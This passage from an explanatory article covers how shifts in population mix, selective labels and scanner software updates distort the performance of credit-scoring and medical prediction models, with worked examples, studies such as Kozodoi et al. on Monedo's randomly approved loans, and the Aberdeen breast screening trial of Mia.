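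The researchers judged the resulting models mainly by the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. In one test, the ages overlapped, from 18 to 80 in the old set and from 57 to 103 in the new one, and there were 20,000 new records, fewer than the 33,123 the researchers calculated they needed. The weighted model had a slope of 0.98, better than a model fitted to all the records equally or to the new ones alone. With 73,660 new records, the model fitted to those alone had a slope of 0.95, slightly better than the weighted model's 0.92. When the old set contained only patients over 75 and the new set only younger ones, the weights of the old records added up to almost nothing, so weighting effectively discarded them. With 20,000 new records, the slope was then 0.77.

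Weighting therefore helped most when the two groups overlapped and recent records were too few to use alone. The evidence comes from a single registry with an artificial split, and at the overall rate 20,000 patients would include only about 42 cardiac arrests. In both tests with overlapping ages, the model fitted to all the records without weights ranked patients best, so weighting improved only calibration. The result of 0.92 against 0.95 is a small penalty, although Elayan and colleagues expect none and therefore recommend using the method routinely.

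They capped the weights at 1 so that no old record could count as more than one patient. The cap prevents a false impression of precision, but it also weakens the correction. In the lending example, older applicants would keep their weight of 0.625, while the weight for younger applicants would fall from 2.5 to 1. Younger applicants would then make up 29% of the weighted records instead of 50%.

### Hard to predict, or too rarely seen

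Averaging and weighting treat the 25% error rate among younger applicants as fixed. Whether anyone can reduce it depends on its cause. Younger people's behavior may be harder to predict from the facts the lender records. If most of them have short credit histories, two applicants with identical records may behave differently, and more records of the same kind will not help the lender tell them apart. The lender would need a different kind of information about them, such as rent payments.

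Alternatively, the model may predict poorly for younger people because the development data included so few of them. Fitting methods usually minimise the average error over all the records, so the model mainly learns the pattern that suits the 80%. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, point out that even a model trained on exactly the right mix can predict poorly for a minority if the boundary between the two outcomes is different for that minority. Adding more records of younger people, giving their records more weight in the fitting or building a separate model for them would help.

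Developers can distinguish the two causes by refitting the model several times, adding more younger people to the training data each time. If the error rate among younger applicants keeps falling, having too few of them in the data was at least part of the problem. If it soon levels off, more accurate predictions for them probably aren't possible from the recorded facts.

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, ran an early experiment of this kind on chest X-rays. They trained neural networks to recognise 14 diseases, using training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were of women. Every training set drawn from the main dataset had 48,568 images, and the men's and women's images included equal numbers of each disease, so neither the amount of data nor the disease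 rate could explain the results. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and found the same pattern with two other network designs and a second dataset.

Networks trained on one sex ranked patients of the other sex less well. When one sex supplied a quarter of the images, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than with an even split. With an even split, the networks did about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone. The experiment doesn't establish the minimum share of images needed from each sex for other models or diseases.

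*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that even networks trained only on women did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so a shortage of women in the training data did not explain every gap. These diseases may be harder to diagnose in women, perhaps because of anatomy. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers another explanation for pneumothorax. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, and a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. The share of patients with drains differed between men and women. The AUC differed significantly between the sexes on a test set with the drains as they naturally occurred, but not on one with drains balanced between them. This doesn't prove that the gap was zero on the balanced set, but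 it suggests that much of the gap came from differences in who had already been treated, which more X-rays of women would not have fixed.

The two causes are harder to separate in the credit evidence. In *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences*, Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) studied car loans that a European bank made between 2003 and 2009. Women took out 27% of the loans and defaulted less often than men (1.30% against 1.82%). A model without sex as an input had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.79 for women on test data. Adding sex to the inputs barely changed either figure. A model fitted only to women reached 0.81, which left most of the gap.

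The women-only model had 220 defaulters to learn from, against 847 for the men-only model. Its AUC fell from 0.89 on the training data to 0.81 on the test data, while the men's model fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. A drop as large as the women's suggests too few training cases. Women's defaults may also be harder to predict from the bank's records, since the women's AUC was lower even on the training data. With only 55 defaulting women in the test set, chance alone could produce a difference of 0.02 between two models.

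### Older patients, younger patients and the choice of measure

Medical studies disagree on which age group prediction models perform worse for. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) compares three models on people aged up to 61 and people over 61. All three had an AUC 0.01 to 0.05 higher for the younger group, and only the largest gap was near the usual threshold for statistical significance. With gaps this small, a moderate change in the age mix would have little effect on how well the models rank patients.

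Another prognostic model had worse discrimination and calibration in older patients. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.93 for patients under 40 and 0.87 for those aged 85 and over. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted risks and observed rates, rose from 0.10 to 0.17. A hospital with mostly very old patients should therefore expect worse performance than the overall figures. The outcome rate also rose with age, from 27% to 60%, and most of the confidence intervals for the age bands overlapped, so the AUC trend is less certain than it looks from the two end points. For Hispanic and Latino patients, the interval was 0.15 wide, too wide to tell whether the model performed worse for them.

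Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found that F1 scores were lowest for patients under 40 in three public chest X-ray datasets. The F1 score combines the share of sick patients a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The under-40s made up 19.1%, 31.8% and 6.3% of the datasets, and their F1 scores were 0.436, 0.622 and 0.339 respectively. The score was higher where they made up more of the data, as one would expect if scarcity were the cause.

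But F1 also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a model finds 80% of sick patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones, whatever their age. If 30% of older patients have the disease, its F1 score for them is 0.79. If only 5% of younger patients have it, the score for them is 0.43, because false alarms outnumber real cases. Since young people generally have less chest disease, part of the gap that Rafferty and Rajan found may be due to prevalence. A table of results by age should therefore give the outcome rate, the share of sick patients found and the share of healthy patients cleared for each group.

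### Lenders that may not record what they need to check

Hospitals can usually make such a table, but lenders may not be able to. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars US lenders from using sex in credit decisions, and they generally may not collect it except for mortgages. The Act allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. A US lender can therefore usually compare the ages in its development data with those of its applicants, but for loans other than mortgages it generally has no direct record of their sex.

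When sex isn't recorded, auditors guess it. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 personal loans from a US online lending platform and estimated each borrower's sex from their first name. Such guesses tend to make differences between groups look smaller. If a model has error rates of 10% and 25% in two groups of equal size, and the guess puts one person in ten from each group in the other, the measured rates will be 11.5% and 23.5%.

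The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues rebuilt one from the same inputs, without sex or race. The rebuilt model was well calibrated for men but slightly overestimated women's risk of default. It also underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. Loans to women earned the lender 9.1% a year, against 8.3% for loans to men, as one would expect if women were paying too much for their level of risk. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) cites another study, which similarly found that women receive lower credit scores than men with the same risk. If the share of women among a lender's applicants rose, a model like this would predict too many defaults overall.

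Adding sex and race to the inputs corrected the calibration but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. Coots and colleagues estimate that the model with these inputs would raise approvals by 1.5 percentage points for women and lower them by half a point for men, but US law would not allow a lender to use it.

Andreeva and Matuszyk found a larger effect on decisions among the unmarried borrowers in their European data. If the bank rejected 60% of them using a model that excluded sex, it would turn away 54% of the women and 65% of the men. With sex included, the figures would be 45% and 71%. Women gained because they were better credit risks. The overall AUC was 0.89 for both models, so a lender that looked only at the AUC would see no reason to prefer either, even though they would lead it to approve different people.

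The European Union and Canada let lenders collect data on sex but not use it as an input to individual lending decisions, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How anti discriminatory measures can worsen AI bias*. Singapore allows both, according to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, which summarizes a simulation by Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*. The simulation compared these legal regimes using records of more than 300,000 borrowers from a lending company. Prohibiting the use of sex substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profit. In one version, letting the models use sex cut women's rejection rate by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged. These decisions were simulated on one company's data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other lenders.

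A lender that records sex can compare the mix and measure errors in each group, even if the model never receives the information. People who defend the prohibition can reply that a woman should not pay more or less for a loan because of how other women have behaved, but that argument has much less force against recording sex than against using it as an input. Kelley and colleagues also found that rebalancing the training data between men and women, which requires knowing each person's sex, reduced discrimination. They argue that firms should at least be able to collect the data to measure discrimination, with more accountability in return.

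The EU's AI Act makes these comparisons harder to avoid. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative for their purpose, and statistically suitable for the groups on whom the system will be used. The article sets no maximum difference in age or sex mix, so providers have to justify their own standard, which will be difficult for those with no record of their applicants' sex.

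These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

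## When outcomes are known only for people who were accepted or treated

A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it accepted. Even if it has a complete file on every applicant, and the applicants have the same mix of ages and sexes as its future customers, it may still not know how many of those it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, a hospital has biopsy results only for patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy. Researchers call outcomes "selective labels" when they exist only for people selected by an earlier decision.

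The amount of harm depends on how the lender chose whom to accept. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) applies a standard classification of missing data to lending. Let A be 1 if the lender accepted an applicant, and so learned the outcome Y, and 0 otherwise. As before, X stands for the recorded inputs.

- Outcomes are missing completely at random if P(A | X, Y) = P(A). Every applicant has the same chance of acceptance, as in a lottery.
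- Outcomes are missing at random given X if P(A | X, Y) = P(A | X). Acceptance depends only on recorded facts, as when a lender always follows a scorecard and keeps all of its inputs.
- Outcomes are missing not at random if acceptance is related to Y even among applicants with the same X. This usually happens because the decision relied on facts that are not in the data.

Lenders that use scorecards don't accept applicants at random. If X explains their decisions, accepted and rejected applicants with the same X default at the same rate. This is the selection on inputs described earlier, and it doesn't harm a model of the right form. Kozodoi and colleagues give two ways X can fail to explain the decisions. Staff may reject someone because of a court judgment that the scorecard doesn't include, or a privacy rule may stop the lender from using an input that its previous scorecard relied on.

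Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical recorded data. Half of them have a good reference and would default at a rate of 5%. The other half have no good reference and would default at a rate of 25%. Staff read the references, accept only the first half, and never enter the references in the database. The lender's records then show 25 defaults among 500 borrowers, or 5%, but the rate among all the applicants would have been 15%. If the lender later replaces its staff with a model fitted to these records, the lender will accept everyone with this profile, expect 50 defaults per 1,000 loans, and get 150. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would make a third of the profit it expected.

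The lender can't detect the problem in its own data, because the database would look exactly the same if the rejected half would also have defaulted at 5%. Recording the references would make the outcomes missing at random given X, but that alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the lender would still have no repayment records for anyone without a reference.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

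Reject inference is a set of methods for including rejected applicants when building or testing a scorecard. Each method has to replace the missing outcomes with an assumption, and the example above shows what happens when that assumption is wrong.

Reweighting gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble rejected applicants. It uses importance weights based on X, so it assumes that outcomes are missing at random given X. In the example, everyone has the same X and therefore the same weight, so the estimate stays at 5%.

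Another method labels the rejects by score. The lender fits a model to accepted borrowers, applies it to the rejects, and records each reject as a default or a repayment depending on whether the score is above a cut-off. This assumes that a model fitted to accepted borrowers is also right about rejects. In the example, the model gives every reject a 5% risk, so the lender records all 500 as repaid. Its estimate falls to 2.5%, which is further from the truth than if it had ignored the rejects. If it had recorded them all as defaults, the estimate would have been 52.5%. The true rate must lie between these two figures, and nothing in the lender's records narrows the range. (Some lenders label rejects using a credit bureau's score instead. This brings in outside information, but the labels are only as good as that score.)

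With parcelling, the lender divides the rejects into bands by score and labels a share of each band as defaults. It can set that share higher than the default rate of accepted borrowers in the same band, to allow for whatever made staff reject these people. The lender gets the correct 15% if it assumes that rejects are five times as risky, but 7.5% if it assumes that they are twice as risky. It has to get the right multiple from a source other than the repayment records.

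The economist James Heckman proposed a model with two equations, one for selection and one for the outcome. In a version for lending,

the lender accepts the applicant if a(X) + u > 0,

the applicant defaults if b(X) + v > 0,

where a and b are functions of the recorded data, and u and v stand for everything relevant that nobody recorded. The model assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution and estimates the correlation between them. A good reference raises u and lowers v, so the correlation in the example is negative, and the model should predict more defaults among rejects than among accepted borrowers with the same X.

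Estimating the correlation reliably requires a variable that affects acceptance but not repayment, such as how strict the employee reviewing the application is. Suppose the lender assigns applications to employees at random. A strict employee accepts only the half of applicants who have references, and 5% of them default. A lenient employee accepts everyone, and 15% default. These rates imply that applicants without references default at a rate of 25%. Without such a variable, the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of normal distributions, which the lender can't check for people it rejected.

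The lender can avoid relying on these assumptions by accepting some rejected applicants at random and observing whether they repay. If it accepts 200 of the 500 rejects by lottery, it can expect about 50 defaults, which gives an estimated default rate of 25% with a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. With the costs above, the expected loss on these loans equals the profit on 50 repaid loans. The lender also has to stop staff from quietly removing the worst applicants from the lottery.

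### What randomly approved loans revealed

Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a lottery of this kind. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, supplied 59,593 applications with 2,409 recorded inputs each. It had accepted 39,579 in the usual way, rejected 18,047, and accepted 1,967 at random. A loan counted as bad if the customer was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the loans accepted in the usual way, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of those accepted at random.

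The researchers built scorecards with several kinds of reject inference and tested them on the randomly approved loans. One of the methods, bias-aware self-learning, was their own. It first discards the rejects least like accepted borrowers, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those most like accepted borrowers, because they add little. A simple logistic regression then scores a random sample of the remaining rejects. Only those with very high or very low scores receive a label, and more of them are labelled bad than good. The method adds these cases to the training data for a more complex model and repeats the process until the results stop improving.

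The last column of the table gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepts the 20 to 40% of applicants with the lowest predicted risk.

| How the scorecard treats rejects | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Labels them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model for yes/no outcomes | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Heckman-type model in two steps | 0.803 | 23.8% |
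| Labels them by bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Labels them by the model's own score | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the established methods made little difference, and two made results much worse. The new method did best, but it prevented only about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. Three of the paper's five authors worked at Monedo during the research, and the results come from one lender, so the new method's advantage needs confirmation elsewhere.

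Monedo approved loans automatically, which suggests that its outcomes were close to missing at random given X. If so, Heckman's model had little to correct. In simulations, it did better than the new method only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the scorecard's decisions. A lender whose staff often overrule the scorecard might therefore prefer Heckman's model.

Selective labels caused a bigger problem for testing than for training. When the researchers tested a scorecard only on accepted borrowers, their estimates were typically off by 0.12 for the AUC and 3.6 percentage points for the bad-loan rate. Reweighting the accepted borrowers hardly helped. The researchers' alternative, Bayesian evaluation, adds rejected applicants to the test data and randomly assigns each one an outcome based on their past score. An applicant whose score implied a 70% risk is counted as a bad loan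 in 70% of the draws. Averaging the results over many draws reduced the typical errors to 0.01 for the AUC and 1.3 percentage points for the bad-loan rate.

Bayesian evaluation also assumes something about rejects, namely that the old scores are roughly right about them. In the example with the references, the old score would give every reject a 5% risk, and the method would again return 5% instead of 15%. The method worked well at Monedo, but only the random loans made it possible to check this. In simulations where an unrecorded fact influenced acceptance, the method became less accurate but still came closer to the truth than testing on accepted borrowers alone.

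Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that using Bayesian evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept would increase a lender's profit by about 8%, or $29.27 per loan. Their training method would add only $2.97 per loan. The calculation combines Monedo's bad-loan rates with simulated loans that average $375 at 17.33% interest, and assumes that the lender loses half of what it is owed on a default. On those terms, a lender breaks even when about 30% of its loans go bad. A scorecard with a bad-loan rate of 22 to 24% leaves little margin, so a lender that underestimates the rate by a few points can easily accept too many applicants.

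The exact size of the gain is unclear. $29.27 is 7.8% of $375, so the "8%" seems to be a share of the amount lent, not of the profit. Elsewhere the paper gives a maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be about $21 per loan. Even this lower figure is several times the gain from better training.

### An unfair comparison between old and new scorecards

Lenders often test a new scorecard against the one they already use. *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation* (Hand and Adams, 2011) shows that this comparison favours the new scorecard if the test includes only customers the old one accepted.

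Suppose that an old and a new scorecard each rate 80% of defaulters and 20% of repayers as risky, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Over all applicants, both have an AUC of 0.80. If the lender has accepted only people whom the old scorecard rated as safe, that scorecard gives every customer the same rating, so its AUC among them is 0.50. The new scorecard still rates 80% of the remaining defaulters and 20% of the remaining repayers as risky, so its AUC is still 0.80. The old scorecard does worse because the only defaulters left in the test are those it missed.

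Real scorecards have many more than two levels, so the old scorecard can still rank the people it accepted, and the bias is smaller. The bias also shrinks as the old and new scores become more alike, because selecting people by the old score then also cuts off the low end of the new scores.

Hand and Adams found the effect in 42,000 personal loans that a large UK bank made between 1994 and 1997. They shuffled the records so that drift over the period would not affect the comparison. They fitted two logistic regression scorecards to 20,000 of the loans, an old one with 6 variables and a new one with 15. The correlation between their scores was 0.37. To imitate selection by the old scorecard, they took the other 22,000 borrowers and kept the 80% with the best old scores. On this selected group, the AUC was 0.633 for the old scorecard and 0.661 for the new one. On all 22,000, it was 0.681 for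 the old scorecard and 0.676 for the new one.

The new scorecard therefore looked better by 0.028 when it was actually worse by 0.005. These differences are small, and Hand and Adams offer the example only as an illustration. But a bank that acted on the first comparison would pay for new software and staff training and get a slightly worse scorecard. Hand and Adams see no way to remove the bias without extra information, and they doubt that lenders would like the methods for getting it. A sample of randomly approved applicants would allow a fair comparison, because neither scorecard was used to select it.

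### Agreement with past rejections

Some developers try to address selective labels by applying the finished model to applicants the lender rejected. Ng, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-BAAM*, did this with a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia. They fitted and tested it on application forms and bank statements from 611 approved applicants, 93 of whom had defaulted. They then applied it to 264 rejected applicants, and it rated 256 as high risk, 8 as medium risk and none as low risk. The researchers concluded that the model captured the real reasons for the rejections and could be extended to new applicants with little credit history.

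The conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. Given the same bank statements, the model would have rated 256 of them as high risk whether, say, 60% or 10% of them would have defaulted, so its ratings can't help show how many would have.

The ratings show that the model and the firm's past decisions tend to agree, perhaps because both respond to low balances or irregular income, but both could be wrong about the same businesses. If the model had instead rated half of the rejected businesses as low risk, Ng and colleagues could not have told whether the model or the firm was wrong. They could test the model by finding out whether the rejected businesses repaid loans from other lenders, or by persuading the firm to approve a few at random.

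They also describe a system in which new versions of the model are tested against the current one and can replace it if they consistently do better. If the tests use only loans that the current model approved, the bias that Hand and Adams describe will favour replacing the current model.

### Estimating errors at a hospital with no outcomes

Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, so medical records lack test results for other patients, just as a lender's records lack repayment outcomes for rejected applicants. Researchers who study diagnosis have long called this verification bias. A hospital that wants to adopt another hospital's model faces two problems, because its patients are different and the original hospital tested only some of the patients it saw.

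Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's average error at the new hospital without any outcomes from that hospital. Suppose that a model is wrong about 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. The original hospital has 500 of each and tested 100 of the younger and 400 of the older, so the error rate among tested patients is 26%. At the new hospital, 80% of patients are younger, and the true error rate would be 14%. Correcting only for who was tested gives 20%, which is the rate over all the original hospital's patients. Correcting only for the difference in age between the two hospitals' patients also happens to give 20%. Each record needs a weight that does both, namely its importance weight divided by the chance that the original hospital tested such a patient:

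younger patients: (0.80 / 0.50) / 0.20 = 8

older patients: (0.20 / 0.50) / 0.80 = 0.5

The weighted error rate is then

(100 × 8 × 10% + 400 × 0.5 × 30%) / (100 × 8 + 400 × 0.5) = 14%.

Weights as large as 8 make an estimate erratic, so the method also fits a second model that predicts, from a patient's inputs, how wrong the first model will be. Averaging those predictions over the new hospital's patients gives a first estimate, which is then corrected using the weighted records from the original hospital. The remaining bias depends on the error in the weights multiplied by the error in the second model, so it is small if either is nearly right.

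The method makes four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same inputs, the original hospital's choice of whom to test is unrelated to the outcome.
- Patients with the same inputs have the same outcome rate at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of being tested.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the original one.

Data can't confirm the first two assumptions. The third would often fail in lending, because a lender that strictly follows a risk threshold never accepts anyone above it. When Kozodoi and colleagues adapted a related method to Monedo's data, its estimates of the bad-loan rate were typically off by 12 percentage points, three times the error of estimates based on accepted borrowers alone. They attribute this to the large number of inputs and the changes they had to make to the method for credit scoring.

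Ulichney and Coston tested their method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. They trained models at one hospital and estimated the models' errors at three others with different patients. When they simulated the outcomes, and so knew the true errors, their method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its typical error was among the lowest, although at one hospital the results were too uncertain to say which method was best.

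They also used four real outcomes from laboratory tests, such as a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Their estimates sometimes differed substantially from simpler ones. For two of the outcomes, the uncorrected error rate was well below their estimate at one or more hospitals. Nobody knows what the untested patients' results would have been, so the results show that the choice of method matters but not which method was right. They ran further simulations in which an unrecorded fact influenced both who was tested and the outcome, as the references did in the lending example. Every method, including the new one, became more biased as that influence grew.

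### When a normal ECG predicts disease

An unrecorded reason for testing can bias an error rate or, worse, reverse a model's ranking. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show this in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, which doctors confirm by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries. Some forms of the syndrome clearly change the ECG, but others, such as unstable angina, may leave it normal.

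Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. Among those with a normal ECG, 100 are ill, and all 100 have worrying symptoms that are not among the model's inputs. Doctors test 90% of these 100 patients and 5% of the other 900. Among those with an abnormal ECG, 400 are ill, and doctors test 90% of all 1,000.

| ECG | Ill, all patients | Ill, tested patients | Ill, untested patients |
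|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 90 of 135 (67%) | 10 of 865 (1%) |
| Abnormal | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

In another case of Berkson's paradox, a model trained on the tested patients will correctly learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk in this group, but it will rank almost everyone in the untested group in the wrong order.

Schubert and colleagues looked for this effect in records from an emergency department in the United States. They trained three ECG models on patients who had a catheter test, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among these patients, the AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770. Patients who had neither this test nor a stress test had no diagnosis to check against, so the researchers used major cardiac events and deaths within 30 days instead. For these untested patients, the AUC was between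 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

They then trained a separate model for each form of the disease on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had a catheter test, and applied the models to the untested American patients. The model for blocked arteries, which usually alter the ECG, had an AUC of 0.709 for events within 30 days. The model for unstable angina had an AUC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had an event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. A model trained on all forms of the disease together had an AUC of 0.517, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

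These results fit the explanation, but selective testing may not account for all of them. Among patients who did have a catheter test, the unstable angina model also tended to give lower scores to those who had 30-day events than to those who didn't (AUC 0.402). This may be because the Chongqing patients without unstable angina included people with heart attacks. A model that learns to tell the two conditions apart will give low scores to patients with heart attacks, which are more dangerous. The 30-day events are also an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis, since people can have them for other reasons.

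The simulations isolate the effect of testing more cleanly. When 70% of the ill patients had a form of the disease that the ECG could not show, and doctors chose whom to test largely by symptoms, the model's AUC among untested patients was 0.378. Weights based on the ECG alone did not change it. In the table, such weights would be the same for all patients with a normal ECG, so 67% of them would still be ill. Weights based on the true chance of testing, including the effect of symptoms, raised the AUC to 0.638. In the table, these weights would make the 90 ill patients count as 100 and the 45 healthy ones as 900, which restores the correct illness rate of 10%.

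Developers rarely know a patient's true chance of being tested, because it depends on what doctors noticed. Schubert and colleagues found that training the model only on the detectable form of the disease also gave an AUC of 0.638, although the predicted risks were less accurate because they left out the undetectable cases. This approach requires records that distinguish the two forms. Developers could also add the reasons for testing, such as symptoms and blood tests, to the model's inputs.

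### Bounds for partly known selection

A developer may know some, but not all, of the reasons why people entered the data. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, calculate how large a model's average error could be then. They consider selection into the whole dataset, such as who attends a particular hospital, and not only missing outcomes.

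Suppose that a hospital's patients are more often employed than the general population. The model is wrong about 10% of employed patients and 30% of unemployed ones, and 90% of the hospital's patients are employed, so the test reports an error rate of 12%. The developer knows the age distribution of the general population but not how employment varies with age. The method first applies importance weights for age. Then, for each kind of record, it finds the employment status that would make that kind most common, and counts the record as if everyone had that status. Ignoring age, the errors are 0.30 / 0.12 = 2.5 times as common among unemployed patients as in the data overall, and the bound is

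12% × 2.5 = 30%.

The error rate can't exceed 30%, however many unemployed people the population contains. When there are many kinds of record, the method takes the worst case for each kind separately, so the bound can be higher than the error in any population that could exist.

The bound holds only if the developer has identified all the variables that drove selection and has them in the development data, and if every kind of person in the population had some chance of entering the data. Liu and colleagues propose a way to use published averages, such as the national employment rate, to find the missing variables. They also offer checks on the assumptions, including one for overlap between the two groups, but these can only suggest that an assumption is wrong.

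They tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme, by simulating a biased selection and predicting various diseases. The bound was at least as high as the true error, allowing for a small tolerance, in 97% of the tests, compared with 82% for the next best method. This comparison favours the bound, because the other methods aim to estimate the error, not to exceed it, and a good estimate will often be slightly too low. A more useful result is that the bound was usually not far above the true error, so its high success rate wasn't just due to its being very loose.

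To test the bound on real selection, the researchers trained models on patients from one Boston hospital and used All of Us to represent the wider population. The bound was close to the true error for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, but the true error for deaths in hospital was unknown. All of Us participants are volunteers, so they are also a selected group.

The method can't help the lender in the references example, because the lender accepted nobody without a reference, so such applicants had no chance of entering the data. From its own records, the lender can tell only that the default rate among all applicants is between 2.5% and 52.5%. To narrow that range without an assumption, it needs to find out whether some of the people without references repay.

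## Checking a model when scanners or their software change

When a hospital buys a new scanner, or the manufacturer updates the software on the old one, the same body can yield a different image. This change, called acquisition shift, can make a model fail even if its development data include the right patients and all their outcomes.

An image goes through several steps before it reaches the model, and each can differ between machines. The detector turns X-rays into numbers, and its pixel size and electronic noise limit how much fine detail the image shows. CT and MRI scanners also need reconstruction, the calculation that turns many separate measurements into a picture. Reconstruction settings that sharpen edges usually add grain. Post-processing then adjusts contrast, brightness and sharpness to suit radiologists. The protocol covers the choices staff make, such as the X-ray dose and how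 they position the patient. Pathology laboratories also stain tissue before scanning it, and their stains and staining methods vary.

Radiologists soon get used to slightly sharper images, but a neural network has only the pixel values, and sharpening may make harmless specks look more like the tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer. If everyone's score rises by a similar amount, as with the blood pressure monitors that all read too high, only the threshold is wrong. The failure is worse if the model has learned to recognise the machine or the hospital instead of the disease, because it may then also rank patients in the wrong order.

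### A threshold in the wrong place

Breast screening services X-ray women without symptoms and recall those with suspicious images for more tests. Suppose a service screens 10,000 women, their scores follow a bell curve, and the service recalls the top 5%. The threshold is then 1.645 standard deviations above the average score. A software update raises every score by 0.61 standard deviations, and nobody moves the threshold. With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, the share of women recalled goes from

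1 − Φ(1.645) = 5%

to

1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.61) = 1 − Φ(1.035) = 15%.

The service now recalls 1,500 women instead of 500. The ranking and the AUC are unchanged, and raising the threshold by 0.61 standard deviations would limit recalls to the original 500.

The next table adds women with cancer, assuming their scores average three standard deviations above everyone else's. The middle column excludes them because there are so few.

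| Scores after the update | Recalled per 10,000 women | Recalled per 100 women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 500 | 91 |
| Up by 0.61 | 1,500 | 98 |
| Down by 0.61 | 120 | 77 |

A rise in scores causes needless worry and work, but staff will notice it within days. A fall is more dangerous because the service recalls fewer women, which can look like an improvement, and misses cancers. Those cancers are found only when they cause symptoms or at the next screen, which in the UK is three years later.

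### What happened in Aberdeen

The breast screening service in Aberdeen tested a commercial system called Mia on stored mammograms from 55,916 women who attended between April 2016 and March 2019. Two people had read each mammogram, with a third to settle disagreements, and the service had recalled 5.0% of the women. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. Its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, advised recalling anyone with a score of at least 0.1117.

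At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test data. Its AUC was 0.95, so it ranked them well. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, which made all five of Aberdeen's machines. But it had not evaluated Mia on the Selenia Dimensions, the Hologic model that Aberdeen used.

Kheiron chose a threshold for Aberdeen using records from 16,204 screens that were left out of the final test. With its first choice, 0.2938, a second problem appeared when the monthly recall rate on four of the machines jumped and stayed high. The data stored with each image showed that Hologic's software had changed from version 1.7 to version 1.8 at that point. Monthly recall rates roughly tripled, from 8.3–13.2% on the old version to 23.8–38.6% on the new one. Kheiron then set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new.

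The table compares the results for the 45,444 women in the test data, of whom 303 had a cancer that routine screening had found.

| Who decides | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 | 74 |
| Mia, threshold for each software version | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 | 21 |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 | 9 |

With the new thresholds, Mia recalled about 16,000 fewer women but missed 21 of the cancers it had previously flagged. It still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader, and its recall rate was above the 9% that the UK programme accepts. Kheiron recommends using Mia together with human readers.

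The evidence that the update caused the jump is unusually strong. The four machines received the update on different dates, and the recall rate on each machine rose when it was updated. Mia did not change during the study. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in much the same range, and it probably would have shifted if different women had started to attend.

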